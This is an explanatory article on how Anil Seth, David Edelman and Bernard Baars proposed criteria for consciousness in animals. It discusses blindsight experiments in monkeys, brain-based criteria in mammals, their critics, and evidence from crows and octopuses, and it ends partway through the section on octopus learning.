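# Anil Seth, David Edelman and Bernard Baars on consciousness in animals

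## Why are criteria needed for consciousness in animals?

Between 2004 and 2009 Anil Seth, Bernard Baars and David B. Edelman published a series of papers on how to tell whether an animal is conscious. Scientists who study consciousness in humans depend on people telling them what they saw, heard or felt, and no other animal has a language for doing this. Seth, Baars and Edelman therefore looked for what accompanies consciousness in the human brain and in human behaviour, then searched other species for the same things.

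In *islands of awareness*, a set of slides for a committee of the US National Academies, Seth defines consciousness as the presence of any subjective experience. An animal is conscious if there is something it is like to be that animal, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. This definition does not require intelligence, language or a sense of self. In *Explanatory Correlates of Consciousness*, Seth (2009) describes consciousness in everyday terms as what we lose when we fall into a dreamless sleep and regain when we wake.

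Consciousness comes in two forms. Primary (or sensory) consciousness is the experience of a present scene of sights, sounds and feelings, without reflection on it. For example, someone who wades into a cold sea feels the cold, hears the waves and sees the glare, all as one scene. Higher-order consciousness is awareness of being aware, with a sense of self and, in richer forms, of past and future. The bather has it on the drive home when thinking, "I was scared in there, and I will be again next summer".

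### What report does for the science

Seth, Baars and Edelman point out in *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals* (2005) that the standard behavioural sign of consciousness in humans is accurate report. An accurate report is a checkable statement, or a voluntary response such as a button press, that shows what the subject perceived.

Much of the science of consciousness depends on people reporting what they experience. In one well-known type of experiment, researchers flash a word on a screen and immediately follow it with a scrambled image, so that the viewer reports no word. The word still activates the brain's word-recognition areas. When the viewer does report the same word, activity also spreads to parietal and prefrontal cortex, towards the top and front of the brain. Baars (2005), in *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, counted more than a dozen replications.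 But the comparison works only because the viewer's reports sort the seen words from the unseen ones. Without the reports, researchers would have two patterns of brain activity and no way to tell which one goes with an experience.

Physiologists doubted early on that watching an animal's behavior was enough to tell whether it is conscious. In *A little history goes a long way*, LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) recall a warning from David Ferrier, who stimulated animal brains with electricity in the late 19th century. He warned that a rabbit that cries out when someone pinches its foot may be showing only a reflex and feel no pain.

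### The authors and their papers

Baars, a psychologist, had already developed global workspace theory when he came to the subject. The theory treats the brain as a large collection of specialised processes that run in parallel and mostly unconsciously. On this theory, a content becomes conscious when it enters a central exchange and from there reaches the rest of the system, much as everyone in a dark auditorium can see the one bright spot on a stage. Before the joint papers, Baars (2000) argued in *On the difficulty of distinguishing between conscious brain functions* that the known brain correlates of consciousness go back at least to early mammals.

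David B. Edelman was first author of the papers on the animals furthest from humans, birds and octopuses. Readers easily confuse him with Gerald M. Edelman, the Nobel laureate who founded the Neurosciences Institute. All three authors worked for a time at the institute in San Diego. The group drew on Gerald Edelman's theory, "neural Darwinism", which explains the brain's development and activity through variation and selection and stresses the dense two-way connections between brain regions. Seth joined the institute in 2001 with a new doctorate. In an obituary of Gerald Edelman, *Darwin's Neuroscientist* (2014), Seth writes that he was drawn there by an approach to consciousness that sought explanations instead of mere correlations. By 2009 Seth had moved to the University of Sussex.

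Seth's own list of works, *Anil Seth publications*, makes it possible to put the papers in order:

- 2004, "Let's not forget about sensory consciousness". This is a short commentary by all three, and the title gives its theme.
- 2005, *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals*. Which properties of human consciousness can researchers test for in other mammals?
- 2005, *Identifying hallmarks of consciousness in non-mammalian species*. Can they do the same for birds, and for cephalopods such as the octopus?
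- 2006, a conference tutorial in Oxford, Edelman and Seth's *A Scientific Method for the Study of Animal Consciousness*. Which species are likely to be conscious, and what would a shared method across disciplines look like?
- 2009, *Animal consciousness: a synthetic approach*. How should anatomy, physiology and behaviour work together as evidence?

In the tutorial abstract, accurate report is the benchmark for consciousness. Animals without language cannot easily provide it, so the abstract proposes that researchers compare brains and also invent ways for animals to report without words. Edelman and Seth had one experiment in mind for this kind of report, which Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published in *Nature* in 1995.

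### Blindsight in monkeys

The experiment builds on a condition in humans called blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, say they are blind in the matching part of their visual field. When asked to guess where a light is, or which way it moved, some of them do far better than chance while insisting that they see nothing. Lawrence Weiskrantz, the Oxford psychologist who studied these patients, named the condition.

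Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, describes using "commentary keys" to study the gap between performance and experience in a patient, G.Y., who had lost the visual cortex on one side in a road accident at the age of eight. G.Y. used two keys to report which direction a spot had moved, guessing if necessary. Two other keys were for a separate response, the commentary, which reported whether G.Y. had had any experience at all, however slight. As the experimenters lowered the contrast of the spot, G.Y. pressed the "aware" key less and less often but kept getting the direction right.

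Monkeys with the same damage also keep some vision. The most famous was Helen, a rhesus monkey whose primary visual cortex Weiskrantz removed in the 1960s. Nicholas Humphrey, then Weiskrantz's student, recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) that Helen at first seemed completely blind. Humphrey played with her and offered treats. Within a week she was reaching to touch a small flashing light, and seven years later she was running around an arena, dodging obstacles and picking peanuts off the floor. Her behaviour doesn't settle whether she had any conscious experience of seeing the peanuts, since G.Y. also performed well without any sense of seeing.

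Cowey and Stoerig studied the question in three macaques. Surgeons had removed the primary visual cortex on one side of each animal's brain, which impaired the opposite half of the visual field and left the other half normal. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the two tasks step by step.

In the localisation task, the monkey started each trial by pressing a square in the middle of a touch screen. A light then flashed briefly in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward for touching the place where it had appeared. The monkeys touched the correct place more than 90% of the time, even when the light fell in the impaired field.

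The detection task added blank trials, in which no light appeared and the correct response was to touch a large white square that stayed on the screen throughout, on the normal side. The square served as the monkey's commentary key, meaning "no stimulus". The animals learned the rule with lights in their good field. They were then tested with a light in the impaired field, of a kind they could locate perfectly well. Intact monkeys touched the light, but the lesioned monkeys touched the white square. Cowey and Stoerig returned to the question in *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997), and all three animals again treated a clearly visible light in the impaired field as a blank.

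### Is a key press a report?

There is a decent case that the monkey's press counts as a report. The monkey learned the meaning of the white square under conditions where the experimenter could check every answer, and it uses the square correctly in its good field. It presses the square voluntarily and gives up a reward by doing so, because touching the light would have earned one. The first task had shown that it could find such lights, so a simple lack of visual ability does not explain the press. Human patients with the same damage behave the same way and also say they saw nothing. In his slides, Seth calls this kind of evidence "implicit behavioural report" and gives Cowey and Stoerig's study as the example.

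The experiment's evidence for consciousness in monkeys is slightly indirect, because its main result concerns lights they apparently did not see. But if a "no stimulus" response means that a monkey had no visual experience of a light in its impaired visual field, then touching a light in the normal field probably means that it did experience that light. This would be primary consciousness in an animal that cannot put its experience into words.

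However, Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, objected that the argument works only if the same things reach consciousness in both tasks, which may not be true. The localisation task has an easy rule, "touch what flashes". The detection task's rule, "touch what flashes, but if nothing flashes touch the white square", takes more working memory, and people whose working memory is busy attend more narrowly and miss things at the edges. So the monkeys might have seen the lights consciously in the localisation task and overlooked them in the detection task. Allen-Hermanson accepts the logical point but doubts this explanation, mostly because the primary visual cortex is an unlikely source of a working-memory deficit. He proposes having the animal make both responses to the same light.

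Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, resolved most of this problem. They trained two macaques to respond with eye movements in two tasks, which they ran in the same session with identical lights. In the forced-choice task, the animal had to look towards one of two positions. In the yes-no task, it looked at the light if there was one and otherwise kept its gaze still. Forced-choice scores can be used to predict how many lights an animal should detect, after correcting for lucky guesses. For example, a score of 90% with two options implies that the animal identified the light on 80% of trials and guessed right on half of the rest. As a control, they showed very faint lights in the normal part of the visual field.

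| Monkey and light | Forced choice, correct | Yes-no hits expected | Yes-no hits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, impaired field | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| A, impaired field | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| T, faint light in normal field | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| A, faint light in normal field | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The shortfall appears only in the impaired field. Dim but ordinary vision does not produce it, and it remained after another analysis separated the animals' sensitivity from their willingness to answer "yes". This is much better evidence than the 1995 result for a real split between locating a light and detecting it. However, the monkeys' response is arguably a worse report, because they signalled "no light" by doing nothing, whereas Cowey and Stoerig's animals had to reach out and touch something.

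The monkeys' response times are another complication. *Are hemianopic monkeys and a human hemianope aware of visual events* (2012) repeated the original procedure with the three monkeys and a fourth (a hemianope is blind in half of the visual field). The monkeys still classed lights in the impaired field as blanks, with rare exceptions, but they touched the white square more slowly after a real light than after a true blank, so the light had registered in some way. G.Y. sometimes spoke of "knowing" that a spot had moved without seeing it, and a monkey with one square for "no stimulus" cannot report that distinction.

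A sceptic can accept all these data and still call the key press a trained discrimination. On this view, the monkey has learned to sort its internal signals into two categories for a reward, and the sorting need not involve any experience. Yoshida and Isa partly agree. They write that the yes-no answer is an introspective report for a person but "an economical decision to obtain juice reward" for the monkey. They also found a sign of this difference, in that their monkeys leaned towards "yes" for lights in the impaired field, while G.Y. leaned towards "no" when reporting but not when allowed to guess. LeDoux and colleagues note that Weiskrantz himself thought visual consciousness in monkeys was "easy to accept, but not to prove".

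The sceptic's point does not refute the experiment, but it shows why the experiment is persuasive. A human's key press is convincing because the person understood the instructions and could explain the answer afterwards, whereas a monkey's is convincing because monkeys resemble humans in the damage, the behaviour and the visual system that produces it. The same key press would be weaker evidence in a species with a very different brain.

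### Looking for too much

One response is to demand cleverer behaviour, such as the beginnings of language, or metacognition (thinking about one's own thoughts). Seth and colleagues wrote their 2005 paper partly to counter the intuition that these are the best tests. Seth's 2008 commentary, "Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness", made a similar objection to a test in which people bet on whether their last answer was right.

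Not everyone would accept the separation. LeDoux and colleagues interpret the history of research on brain-damaged patients as suggesting that consciousness consists in part of higher cognitive processes, which depend partly on prefrontal cortex. If they are right, a test of metacognition may be a better test of consciousness than Seth and colleagues allow.

In Seth, Edelman and Baars's view, an animal could experience sights, sounds and feelings without ever reflecting on them. It would fail every test of language or metacognition, but this would not show whether it had primary consciousness. They suggested that brain evidence may be easier to compare across species.

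## What criteria did the 2005 paper propose, and do other mammals meet them?

Seth and colleagues based their three core criteria on brain evidence from the thalamocortical system, which consists of the cortex, the thalamus beneath it and the dense two-way connections between them. First, the system's electrical activity is fast, irregular and low in amplitude when a person is conscious. Second, consciousness depends on the system being intact. Third, activity during consciousness spreads widely through the system, in a pattern that changes with what the person is doing.

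Seth, Edelman and Baars reported that other mammals show the same features and took this to suggest that consciousness is "a major biological adaptation in mammals". Baars had already presented much of the evidence in a 2000 paper in the journal *Animal Welfare*, where he made the case more strongly than in the joint paper.

### Fast, irregular brain waves

An EEG records the brain's electrical activity, usually from electrodes on the scalp. The waves are small, fast and irregular when a person is awake, and large, slow and regular in deep sleep. The waves in deep sleep are large because billions of neurons in the cortex and thalamus fire in bursts and then pause together, even when they are a centimetre or more apart, so their tiny voltages add up. When a person is awake, these neurons fire at different moments and their voltages largely cancel out.

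The waves of deep sleep, called delta waves, repeat one to four times a second (1–4 Hz). *Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates* gives 20–70 Hz as typical of waking and of REM sleep, the stage in which people most often have vivid dreams. This supports the criterion, because a dreaming person lies still and ignores the room but is having experiences, and their EEG looks much like that of someone awake.

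Slow waves also appear in coma, under deep general anaesthesia and in absence seizures, in which a person with epilepsy briefly stops responding. In all these states, people fail to report things they would notice when awake.

Baars found the same contrast between waking and deep sleep in every mammal that researchers had recorded over some seventy years. Sleep researchers treat humans, monkeys and cats as nearly interchangeable. Other mammals meet this criterion more clearly than the other two.

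The criterion is also fairly modest. In the late 20th century, some neuroscientists, including Francis Crick, argued more specifically that fast "gamma" oscillations bind an object's colour and shape into one experience. That idea is still controversial, but the contrast between waking and deep sleep does not depend on it.

### The cortex and the thalamus

Consciousness depends much more on particular circuits than on the amount of brain tissue. Damage to less than a cubic centimetre of the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem, can abolish waking consciousness, as can even smaller cuts to the intralaminar nuclei on both sides of the thalamus. Yet surgeons can remove an entire cerebral hemisphere without putting the patient into a coma. People also still have conscious experiences after damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, although it contains more neurons than the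 cortex.

*Neural representations of the sense of self* recounts the classic experiments on cats, in which Moruzzi, Magoun and others showed around 1950 that the brainstem rouses the cortex. When an animal wakes, neurons in the brainstem start firing faster before those in the intralaminar thalamus do, so the brainstem may trigger waking while the thalamus sustains it.

What a person is conscious of seems to depend on the cortex. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reviews the evidence from brain damage, which can remove one kind of experience and leave others. Damage to area V5 takes away the experience of motion, and damage to V4 takes away colour. Macaques have the same visual areas, and the blindsight experiments showed that losing the primary visual cortex affects them much as it affects people.

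In their 2006 tutorial, Edelman and Seth said that an intact thalamocortical system is "necessary for mammalian consciousness" and that its basic structure has lasted among mammals for some 200 million years. All mammals have one, so they meet the anatomical criterion. It is less certain that the system has the same function in all of them. Baars allowed in 2000 that vision in early mammals may have relied more on the midbrain. *Global Workspace Dynamics*, a later paper on his theory, claims support for a "cortex plus thalamus" account of conscious contents "at least in humans and other primates", without extending the claim to all mammals.

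### Activity that spreads with the task

The masked-word experiments, in which activity spreads further when the viewer reports the word, are the main human evidence for the third criterion. Further evidence comes from patients in a vegetative state, who open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, a paper on diagnosing such patients, distinguishes arousal, which the brainstem supports, from awareness, which depends on areas across the cortex combining their information. A sound or a pinch may still activate the first sensory areas of a vegetative patient's cortex, but the activity tends not to spread further.

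The best animal evidence in Baars's 2000 paper comes from binocular rivalry. When one eye is shown a face and the other a pattern, a person sees the face for a few seconds, then the pattern, then the face again. The images never change, so any brain activity that changes with the switches is related to what the person experiences. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained macaques to signal with levers which image they saw, and recorded from single neurons as they did so. In the early visual areas, many neurons' firing did not change with the switches. In the inferotemporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects, about 90% fired only when the monkey reported seeing the image they responded to most strongly.

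This result shows that activity late in the visual system follows what the monkey reports, but not that the activity spreads across the whole brain. The evidence from other mammals is therefore more limited here than for the EEG.

Ehret and Romand (2022), in *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, took a more direct approach by comparing the timing of brain responses in humans and other animals. They used studies in which people said whether they had noticed a stimulus to work out how long after the stimulus the brain responses associated with noticing it appear. They then found responses with matching timing in published recordings from several mammals. This is useful support, though it depends on the assumption that a response with the same timing has the same meaning in another species.

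Researchers have begun to doubt that conscious activity needs to spread so far, even in humans. Some now think the essential activity is mainly in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex, and that the frontal activity comes from monitoring the task and preparing the report. If they are right, the activity looked widespread partly because experimenters asked people questions, and small frontal lobes would count little against a mammal on this criterion.

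### More than a dozen further properties

Seth and colleagues also suggested more than a dozen additional properties of human consciousness that researchers could use to test predictions about other species. Baars had already described several signs of this kind in 2000, some of them in behaviour that anyone can watch:

| Sign in Baars's 2000 paper | What it means | How to test it in an animal |
|---|---|---|
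| Accurate report | The subject responds voluntarily and correctly to what it perceived | Train the animal to match a tone with the same note an octave up, and to tell it from a note a half-tone away |
| Limited capacity | Competing streams of sensory information get in each other's way | Distract the animal while it attends to something and see what it misses |
| Orienting | Turning the eyes or ears to something brings it into consciousness | Record whether the animal turns towards new sights and sounds |
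| Exploration | The subject seeks out new information | See whether the animal will work for a look at something new |
| States of alertness | Alertness, drowsiness and sleep look different from outside | Compare the animal's behaviour with its EEG through the day |
| Chemical control of waking | Cell groups in the brainstem release substances across the forebrain that regulate waking, sleep and dreaming | Measure the activity of these cells in each state |

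Baars illustrates limited capacity with a giraffe at a water hole. While its head is down to drink, it can't also watch its calf or look out for lions, and predators take advantage of this.

None of these signs is much evidence of consciousness on its own. Orienting is probably the weakest, because mammals that have lost their cortex still turn towards things, feed and move their eyes. Accurate report, the standard used for humans, is the strongest.

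In a companion paper, *Neural darwinism and consciousness* (2005), Seth and Baars published a separate list of 16 properties to test Gerald Edelman's theory of neural Darwinism. According to the theory, consciousness arises from two-way signalling among groups of neurons in the thalamocortical system, which together form a "dynamic core". The core can enter an enormous number of states, and telling these states apart lets an animal connect what it perceives now with what it has learned to value or avoid. Seth and Baars concluded that no theory yet explained all 16 properties, but that neural Darwinism did well.

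*Human Consciousness* points out that some of the 16 items overlap, such as the involvement of the thalamocortical core and widespread brain effects, while "fleetingness" and "stability" seem to contradict each other. The contradiction is not very serious, because a room can look stable while the things a person notices in it change from second to second. The overlap matters more, because if two items measure nearly the same thing, an animal that has both gets credit twice. This makes a long list of matches seem like stronger evidence than it is.

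### Which criteria are necessary?

Edelman and Seth called only an intact thalamocortical system necessary for consciousness, and only in mammals. The fast EEG and the widespread activity normally indicate that this system is working as it does in conscious states. The further properties are supporting evidence, so a species could lack one and still have a good overall case.

No single criterion is enough to establish consciousness. A person in dreamless sleep is unconscious but has an intact thalamocortical system. An absence seizure involves large parts of the cortex at once, yet the person is unconscious. A fast EEG is little evidence of whether an awake patient has noticed a particular light. The argument therefore depends on several kinds of evidence supporting the same conclusion.

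### The argument from homology

A homology is a likeness that species inherit from a common ancestor. Set out in steps, the argument for other mammals is:

1. In humans, consciousness comes and goes with a particular pattern of activity in the thalamocortical system.
2. Other mammals have this system, and its activity changes in the same way between waking, deep sleep and anaesthesia.
3. Mammals share the system because they inherited it from a common ancestor.
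4. When species inherit the same structure and it works in the same way, it probably does the same job in each, unless there is evidence of a relevant difference.
5. Nobody has found a difference between human brains and other mammals' brains that matters for primary consciousness.

**Conclusion:** other mammals probably have primary consciousness.

The case is easiest to make for the macaque. When it falls asleep, its EEG changes as ours does. Its visual cortex has the same main areas as ours, and damage to the primary visual cortex produces something very like human blindsight. In the rivalry experiments, the activity of neurons in its object areas follows the image it reports seeing. So for vision at least, studies of the macaque itself link brain activity with report, and the argument requires only a small inference from humans to monkeys.

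Rats share the EEG pattern and the brainstem chemistry, and waking switches on genes in their brains that play a part in learning. But Baars offered no rat experiment comparable to those on blindsight or binocular rivalry, so the case for rats depends much more on step 4.

Step 4 is also likely to draw criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* points out that evolutionary continuity does not guarantee shared abilities, since humans can learn to play chess and our closest relatives can't. That is true, but the comparison is not quite fair. There seems to be a brain pattern that humans need for consciousness and that appears in every mammal on waking, and nobody has found such a pattern for chess.

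Step 5 may be more vulnerable. Baars thought that the size of the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, was irrelevant to primary consciousness. LeDoux and colleagues hold that consciousness depends partly on higher cognition and the prefrontal cortex. If they are right, the human prefrontal cortex could be the kind of difference that Baars failed to find.

Baars thought the evidence was strong enough to shift the burden of proof. He argued that we infer that other people are conscious from their behaviour and brains, and that the evidence in other mammals is "essentially identical", so we should accept it in both cases or in neither. This goes too far, because other people also tell us about their experiences in detail, and each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can be conscious. Consciousness is the best explanation of the evidence in other mammals, but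 a sceptic can consistently ask for more evidence.

### Does the human benchmark leave out other minds?

A method that starts from humans makes minds like ours the easiest to recognise. An animal could be conscious through brain activity that no human has, and it would then fail every test on the list.

The reply is that a close match is evidence for consciousness, while a mismatch may only mean that the animal's brain works differently. Seth and colleagues expected the similarities to be more distant outside mammals and hoped that further knowledge would allow "deeper" predictions. But researchers would still have to validate any new test. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues treat this as a fundamental difficulty for the whole field. Researchers can check a test against people's reports of what they experienced, but that check becomes less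 useful the further a species is from humans.

The benchmark can also produce false positives, because humans share much unconscious brain machinery with other mammals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, LeDoux has argued that a "defensive survival circuit" controls much of what we call a fear response in humans and other mammals, and that it can work without conscious fear. A rat that freezes at the smell of a cat may share only this circuit with us. Seth and colleagues' criteria avoid the worst of this problem because they are based on brain activity that differs between conscious and unconscious states in people, so a circuit that works equally well in both would not meet them.

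### Is the cortex really necessary?

In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker challenged the claim that consciousness requires a cortex. He described children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. Merker spent a week with several of them and their families. The children were awake and alert, and smiled, laughed and cried in ways that suited the situation. Some recognised familiar people or preferred certain tunes. Scraps of cortex often survive, but they do not explain this behaviour well, because they are mostly in visual areas and the children usually hear better than they see. Merker concluded that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness.

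One answer is that the behaviour might be unconscious, as in blindsight. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, adaptive behaviour can survive the loss of the cortex, but it is limited. Rats without a cortex still feed and orient themselves, but they cope badly with complicated spaces and easily become trapped on platforms. If the brainstem were enough for visual experience, it would also be hard to explain why damage to one small cortical area abolishes the experience of colour or motion.

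This reply works better for vision than for feeling. Losing V4 removes colour vision, but that gives no reason to think that a child who laughs at a tune feels no pleasure. *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness*, which Philip Low wrote in 2012, makes a similar point, stating that lacking a neocortex "does not appear to preclude" emotional states. David Edelman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, helped to edit the declaration.

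If Merker is right, the thalamocortical system is not necessary for every form of consciousness, even in mammals. But the conclusion about other mammals would still hold, because they all have a brainstem too. Merker's argument would also imply that more animals are conscious.

### Can a person be conscious with slow waves?

Work since 2005 has challenged the EEG criterion. *Consciousness Among Delta Waves* (Frohlich, Toker and Monti, 2021) describes people who were conscious despite having large delta waves, the slow waves that normally mark deep sleep. The clearest cases are children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition that causes severe learning disability. Their waking EEG is full of these waves, but they play, laugh and pursue what they want. Similar waves occur in some awake people with Rett syndrome or certain prolonged seizures.

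EEG can be a misleading sign of whether an animal is awake. In 1952 the pharmacologist Abraham Wikler gave dogs atropine, which blocks some of the effects of the brain chemical acetylcholine. Their EEG looked like sleep, but the dogs were up and behaving as if awake.

So slow waves do not prove that a person or an animal is unconscious. This weakens the case for consciousness in mammals less than it might seem to, because that case starts from the fast activity of healthy, waking animals. But researchers should not rule out consciousness based on the EEG's speed alone. Frohlich and colleagues recommend also measuring the signal's complexity, meaning how varied and hard to predict it is. A brain can produce large slow waves and complex activity at the same time.

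Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues developed one such measure in 2013. They sent a magnetic pulse through the skull into the cortex and recorded the brain's response with EEG. In a waking person, the pulse sets off a complicated pattern across many areas, which a computer can't compress much. In deep sleep or under many anaesthetics, the response is either local or the same everywhere, so it compresses well. The person doesn't have to say or do anything, which makes the measure attractive for studying animals. Alessandro Arena and colleagues (2021) adapted it for rats, using an electrical pulse inside the brain instead of a magnetic one. The rats' responses were complex when they were awake and became much simpler under the anaesthetics propofol and sevoflurane.

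## Can the method reach birds and octopuses?

The case for consciousness in other mammals relies on a brain system that all mammals inherited. The case is harder to make for birds and octopuses, because a bird has no six-layered cortex like ours and an octopus shares almost none of its brain's history with us. The lines leading to octopuses and vertebrates split about 550 million years ago, according to the Bernstein Network (2023), a German association of computational neuroscientists. In a later talk, *Reconstructing the Natural History of Awareness*, David Edelman describes the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans as a blind worm without a central nervous system.

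So the argument has to move from homology to analogy, meaning a similarity in function that evolved separately. The octopus eye, for example, evolved independently of ours and focuses by moving a lens back and forth, as a camera does. We call it an eye because we know what eyes do and can check that this one does it. We can't check for consciousness in the same way, because nobody has shown which features of a human brain produce it. A similarity between an octopus's brain and ours might therefore be important for consciousness or have nothing to do with it.

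In *Identifying hallmarks of consciousness in non-mammalian species* (2005), Edelman, Baars and Seth asked whether researchers could establish necessary conditions for consciousness in animals as different as birds and cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They concluded that there was a strong case for birds and the case for cephalopods "remains open".

### Four steps from humans to other species

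Edelman and Seth developed this into a general framework in their 2009 paper. They called it a "synthetic approach" because it combines anatomy, physiology and behaviour. Edelman and Seth had already sketched most of it in their 2006 tutorial. Set out in steps, it looks like this:

1. Take humans as the benchmark, and use their reports to find the brain structures and activity that accompany consciousness.
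2. Look in the other species for structures that do the same work, whether it inherited them or evolved them separately.
3. Record from these structures and look for activity like that of a conscious human brain.
4. Design behaviour that can stand in for report, as the commentary key did for monkeys.

Each step provides little evidence on its own. Researchers may find a promising structure without knowing what it does in a waking animal, or see a clever response that the animal might have produced unconsciously. By 2009, researchers had taken all four steps for vision in macaques.

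Gaidos interviewed David Edelman about the framework in the *Science News* article *Humans wonder, anybody home?* (2009). Edelman said that scientists knew nothing about which brain areas would matter in many animals, but that the human data suggested "where to look and what to look for". In his view, primary consciousness needs at least a circuit that can combine attention with short-term memory.

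In his National Academies slides, Seth warns of two mistakes in using humans as a benchmark. Anthropomorphism is wrongly crediting an animal with consciousness because of a superficial likeness to us, and anthropocentrism is wrongly denying it because of a superficial difference. The octopus tempts us into both mistakes because it seems to look back at us with camera-like eyes but has a brain that looks nothing like ours.

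### Alex and the bird brain

Alex, an African grey parrot, took part in research for 30 years before his death in 2007. He learned more than 100 words and could distinguish colours and numbers. This is closer to accurate report in the human sense than most animals come, so Alex's training is a good example of the fourth step. But a sceptic can call a spoken "green" a trained response, just like the monkey's key press. Alex's trainer, Irene Pepperberg, writes in *Comments on Consciousness in Grey Parrots* that scientists still have no definitive answer about consciousness in other animals.

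The second step was long difficult to apply to birds because anatomists thought that a bird's forebrain consisted mostly of basal ganglia, which in mammals lie deep beneath the cortex. The forebrain therefore seemed to contain little that could be compared with a cortex. *Avian brains and a new understanding of vertebrate brain evolution* (Jarvis, Güntürkün and Bruce, 2005) helped to overturn this view. Birds have a large pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. Its cells form clusters instead of layers, but it supports abilities that match those of many mammals and in some species exceed them.

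There was less evidence for the third step. In 2009, Gaidos reported that nobody had yet found in birds the cortical loops that accompany consciousness in humans. Low's Cambridge Declaration cites some physiological evidence from sleep, including REM sleep in birds and patterns of brain activity in zebra finches that scientists had thought required a neocortex.

### Crows that report faint stimuli

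Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, took the third and fourth steps together. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes how they trained two carrion crows to report whether a visual stimulus had appeared. Some stimuli were so faint that a crow detected only about half of them. After a short delay, a cue told the crow which response meant "yes" on that trial. The crow could not plan its movement before the cue, so neural activity during the delay was not simply preparation for moving.

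Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from single neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), an area of the pallium that does work like that of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Early activity, which peaked about 225 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, mainly tracked the stimulus's physical intensity. Activity from about 380 to 1,000 milliseconds tracked the crow's answer. For the same faint stimulus, neurons fired when the crow went on to answer "yes" but not when it answered "no". They also fired when the crow wrongly answered "yes" to a blank.

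In *The conscious crow*, Güntürkün (2021) took the result to imply that brains unlike those of mammals can carry out the computations for consciousness in similar ways. Nieder offers two explanations in the University of Tübingen's *Tuebingen researchers show conscious processes in birds brains for the first time*. Conscious perception may have arisen in the last common ancestor of crows and humans, 320 million years ago, which would make it a homology. Alternatively, the two lines may have evolved it separately.

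*Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, a critical article from 2024, accepts the data but not the conclusion. It argues that the crows made a perceptual decision about whether a stimulus was there, and that the experiment doesn't show whether an experience accompanied that decision. Sceptics make the same objection to the blindsight experiments, and it is stronger when the brain is so unlike ours.

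Frontal activity in humans may reflect the report rather than the experience, and this doubt also applies to crows because the NCL resembles the prefrontal cortex. In a follow-up, *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, Wagener and Nieder found separate groups of crow neurons for "stimulus present" and "stimulus absent", and they interpret both as neural correlates of subjective states. But one would also expect some neurons to fire for "absent" if the NCL encodes the crow's answer. Ehret and Romand avoid part of this problem by treating the early response as the sign of awareness, though that response mostly follows the strength of the stimulus.

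### How well do birds fit the theories?

In *Conscious birds*, Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) compared the evidence from birds with three theories of consciousness, including the neural version of Baars's global workspace theory.

| Theory | What a conscious brain needs | Evidence from birds |
|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | Central hubs that spread information to specialised areas across the brain | The NCL and a few other hubs have dense connections with each other and with specialised areas |
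| Recurrent processing | Signals that return from later to earlier stages of sensory processing | The return connections exist, but nobody has tested whether perception depends on them |
| Integrated information | A system whose parts affect one another so much that the whole generates more information than the parts do separately | Nobody has measured this in birds, even indirectly |

The anatomical evidence for the second step now looks much stronger than it did in 2009. New imaging has revealed layers and columns in the sensory parts of the bird pallium, much like those of a cortex. The NCL has no such layers, so if its activity contributes to a crow's experience, not every brain region that contributes to consciousness has to be layered.

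The review also describes a pigeon experiment that contributes to the fourth step. Vetter and colleagues showed flashing spots to pigeons, and the spots could appear to move horizontally or vertically. The pigeons' responses switched between the two over time although the display stayed the same, much as people's reports do. Recording from a pigeon's visual areas during this task would match the macaque rivalry experiments more closely than the crow study does, and would help to separate perception from the decision about a faint stimulus.

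For the third step, Maldarelli and Güntürkün recommend giving birds the pulse test of complexity, which researchers have already adapted for rats. The test doesn't require the animal to make a decision.

### The octopus's lobes and arms

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, about two thirds of them outside the central brain. Its large optic lobes sit behind the eyes, and each arm has a nervous system that can control much of that arm's movement. An octopus has no cortex or thalamus, so the second step requires finding lobes with similar functions.

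In *Cephalopod Behavior*, a review that David Edelman co-wrote, Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022) suggest that the dorsal basal and subvertical lobes act rather like the thalamus, receiving signals from all over the body and passing them on. They liken the frontal and vertical lobes, which combine the signals and help to produce a response, to the cortex.

But in his talk, Edelman compares the vertical lobe and the neighbouring superior frontal lobe mainly with the hippocampus, which mammals need for forming memories. He suggests that they may be a hybrid of hippocampus and cortex and adds, "We're not really sure." The difference matters because people with severe damage to the hippocampus can't form lasting memories of new events, but they are plainly conscious. If the vertical lobe is mostly a memory organ, it is much weaker evidence of consciousness in an octopus than an analog of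 the cortex would be.

Octopuses learn well. They work out new ways to open clams and mussels, and they use cues to find their way through mazes. An octopus that gets a shock from a ball on a stick learns to avoid the ball. Octopus synapses can also strengthen through long-term potentiation, a lasting change that supports memory in vertebrates too.

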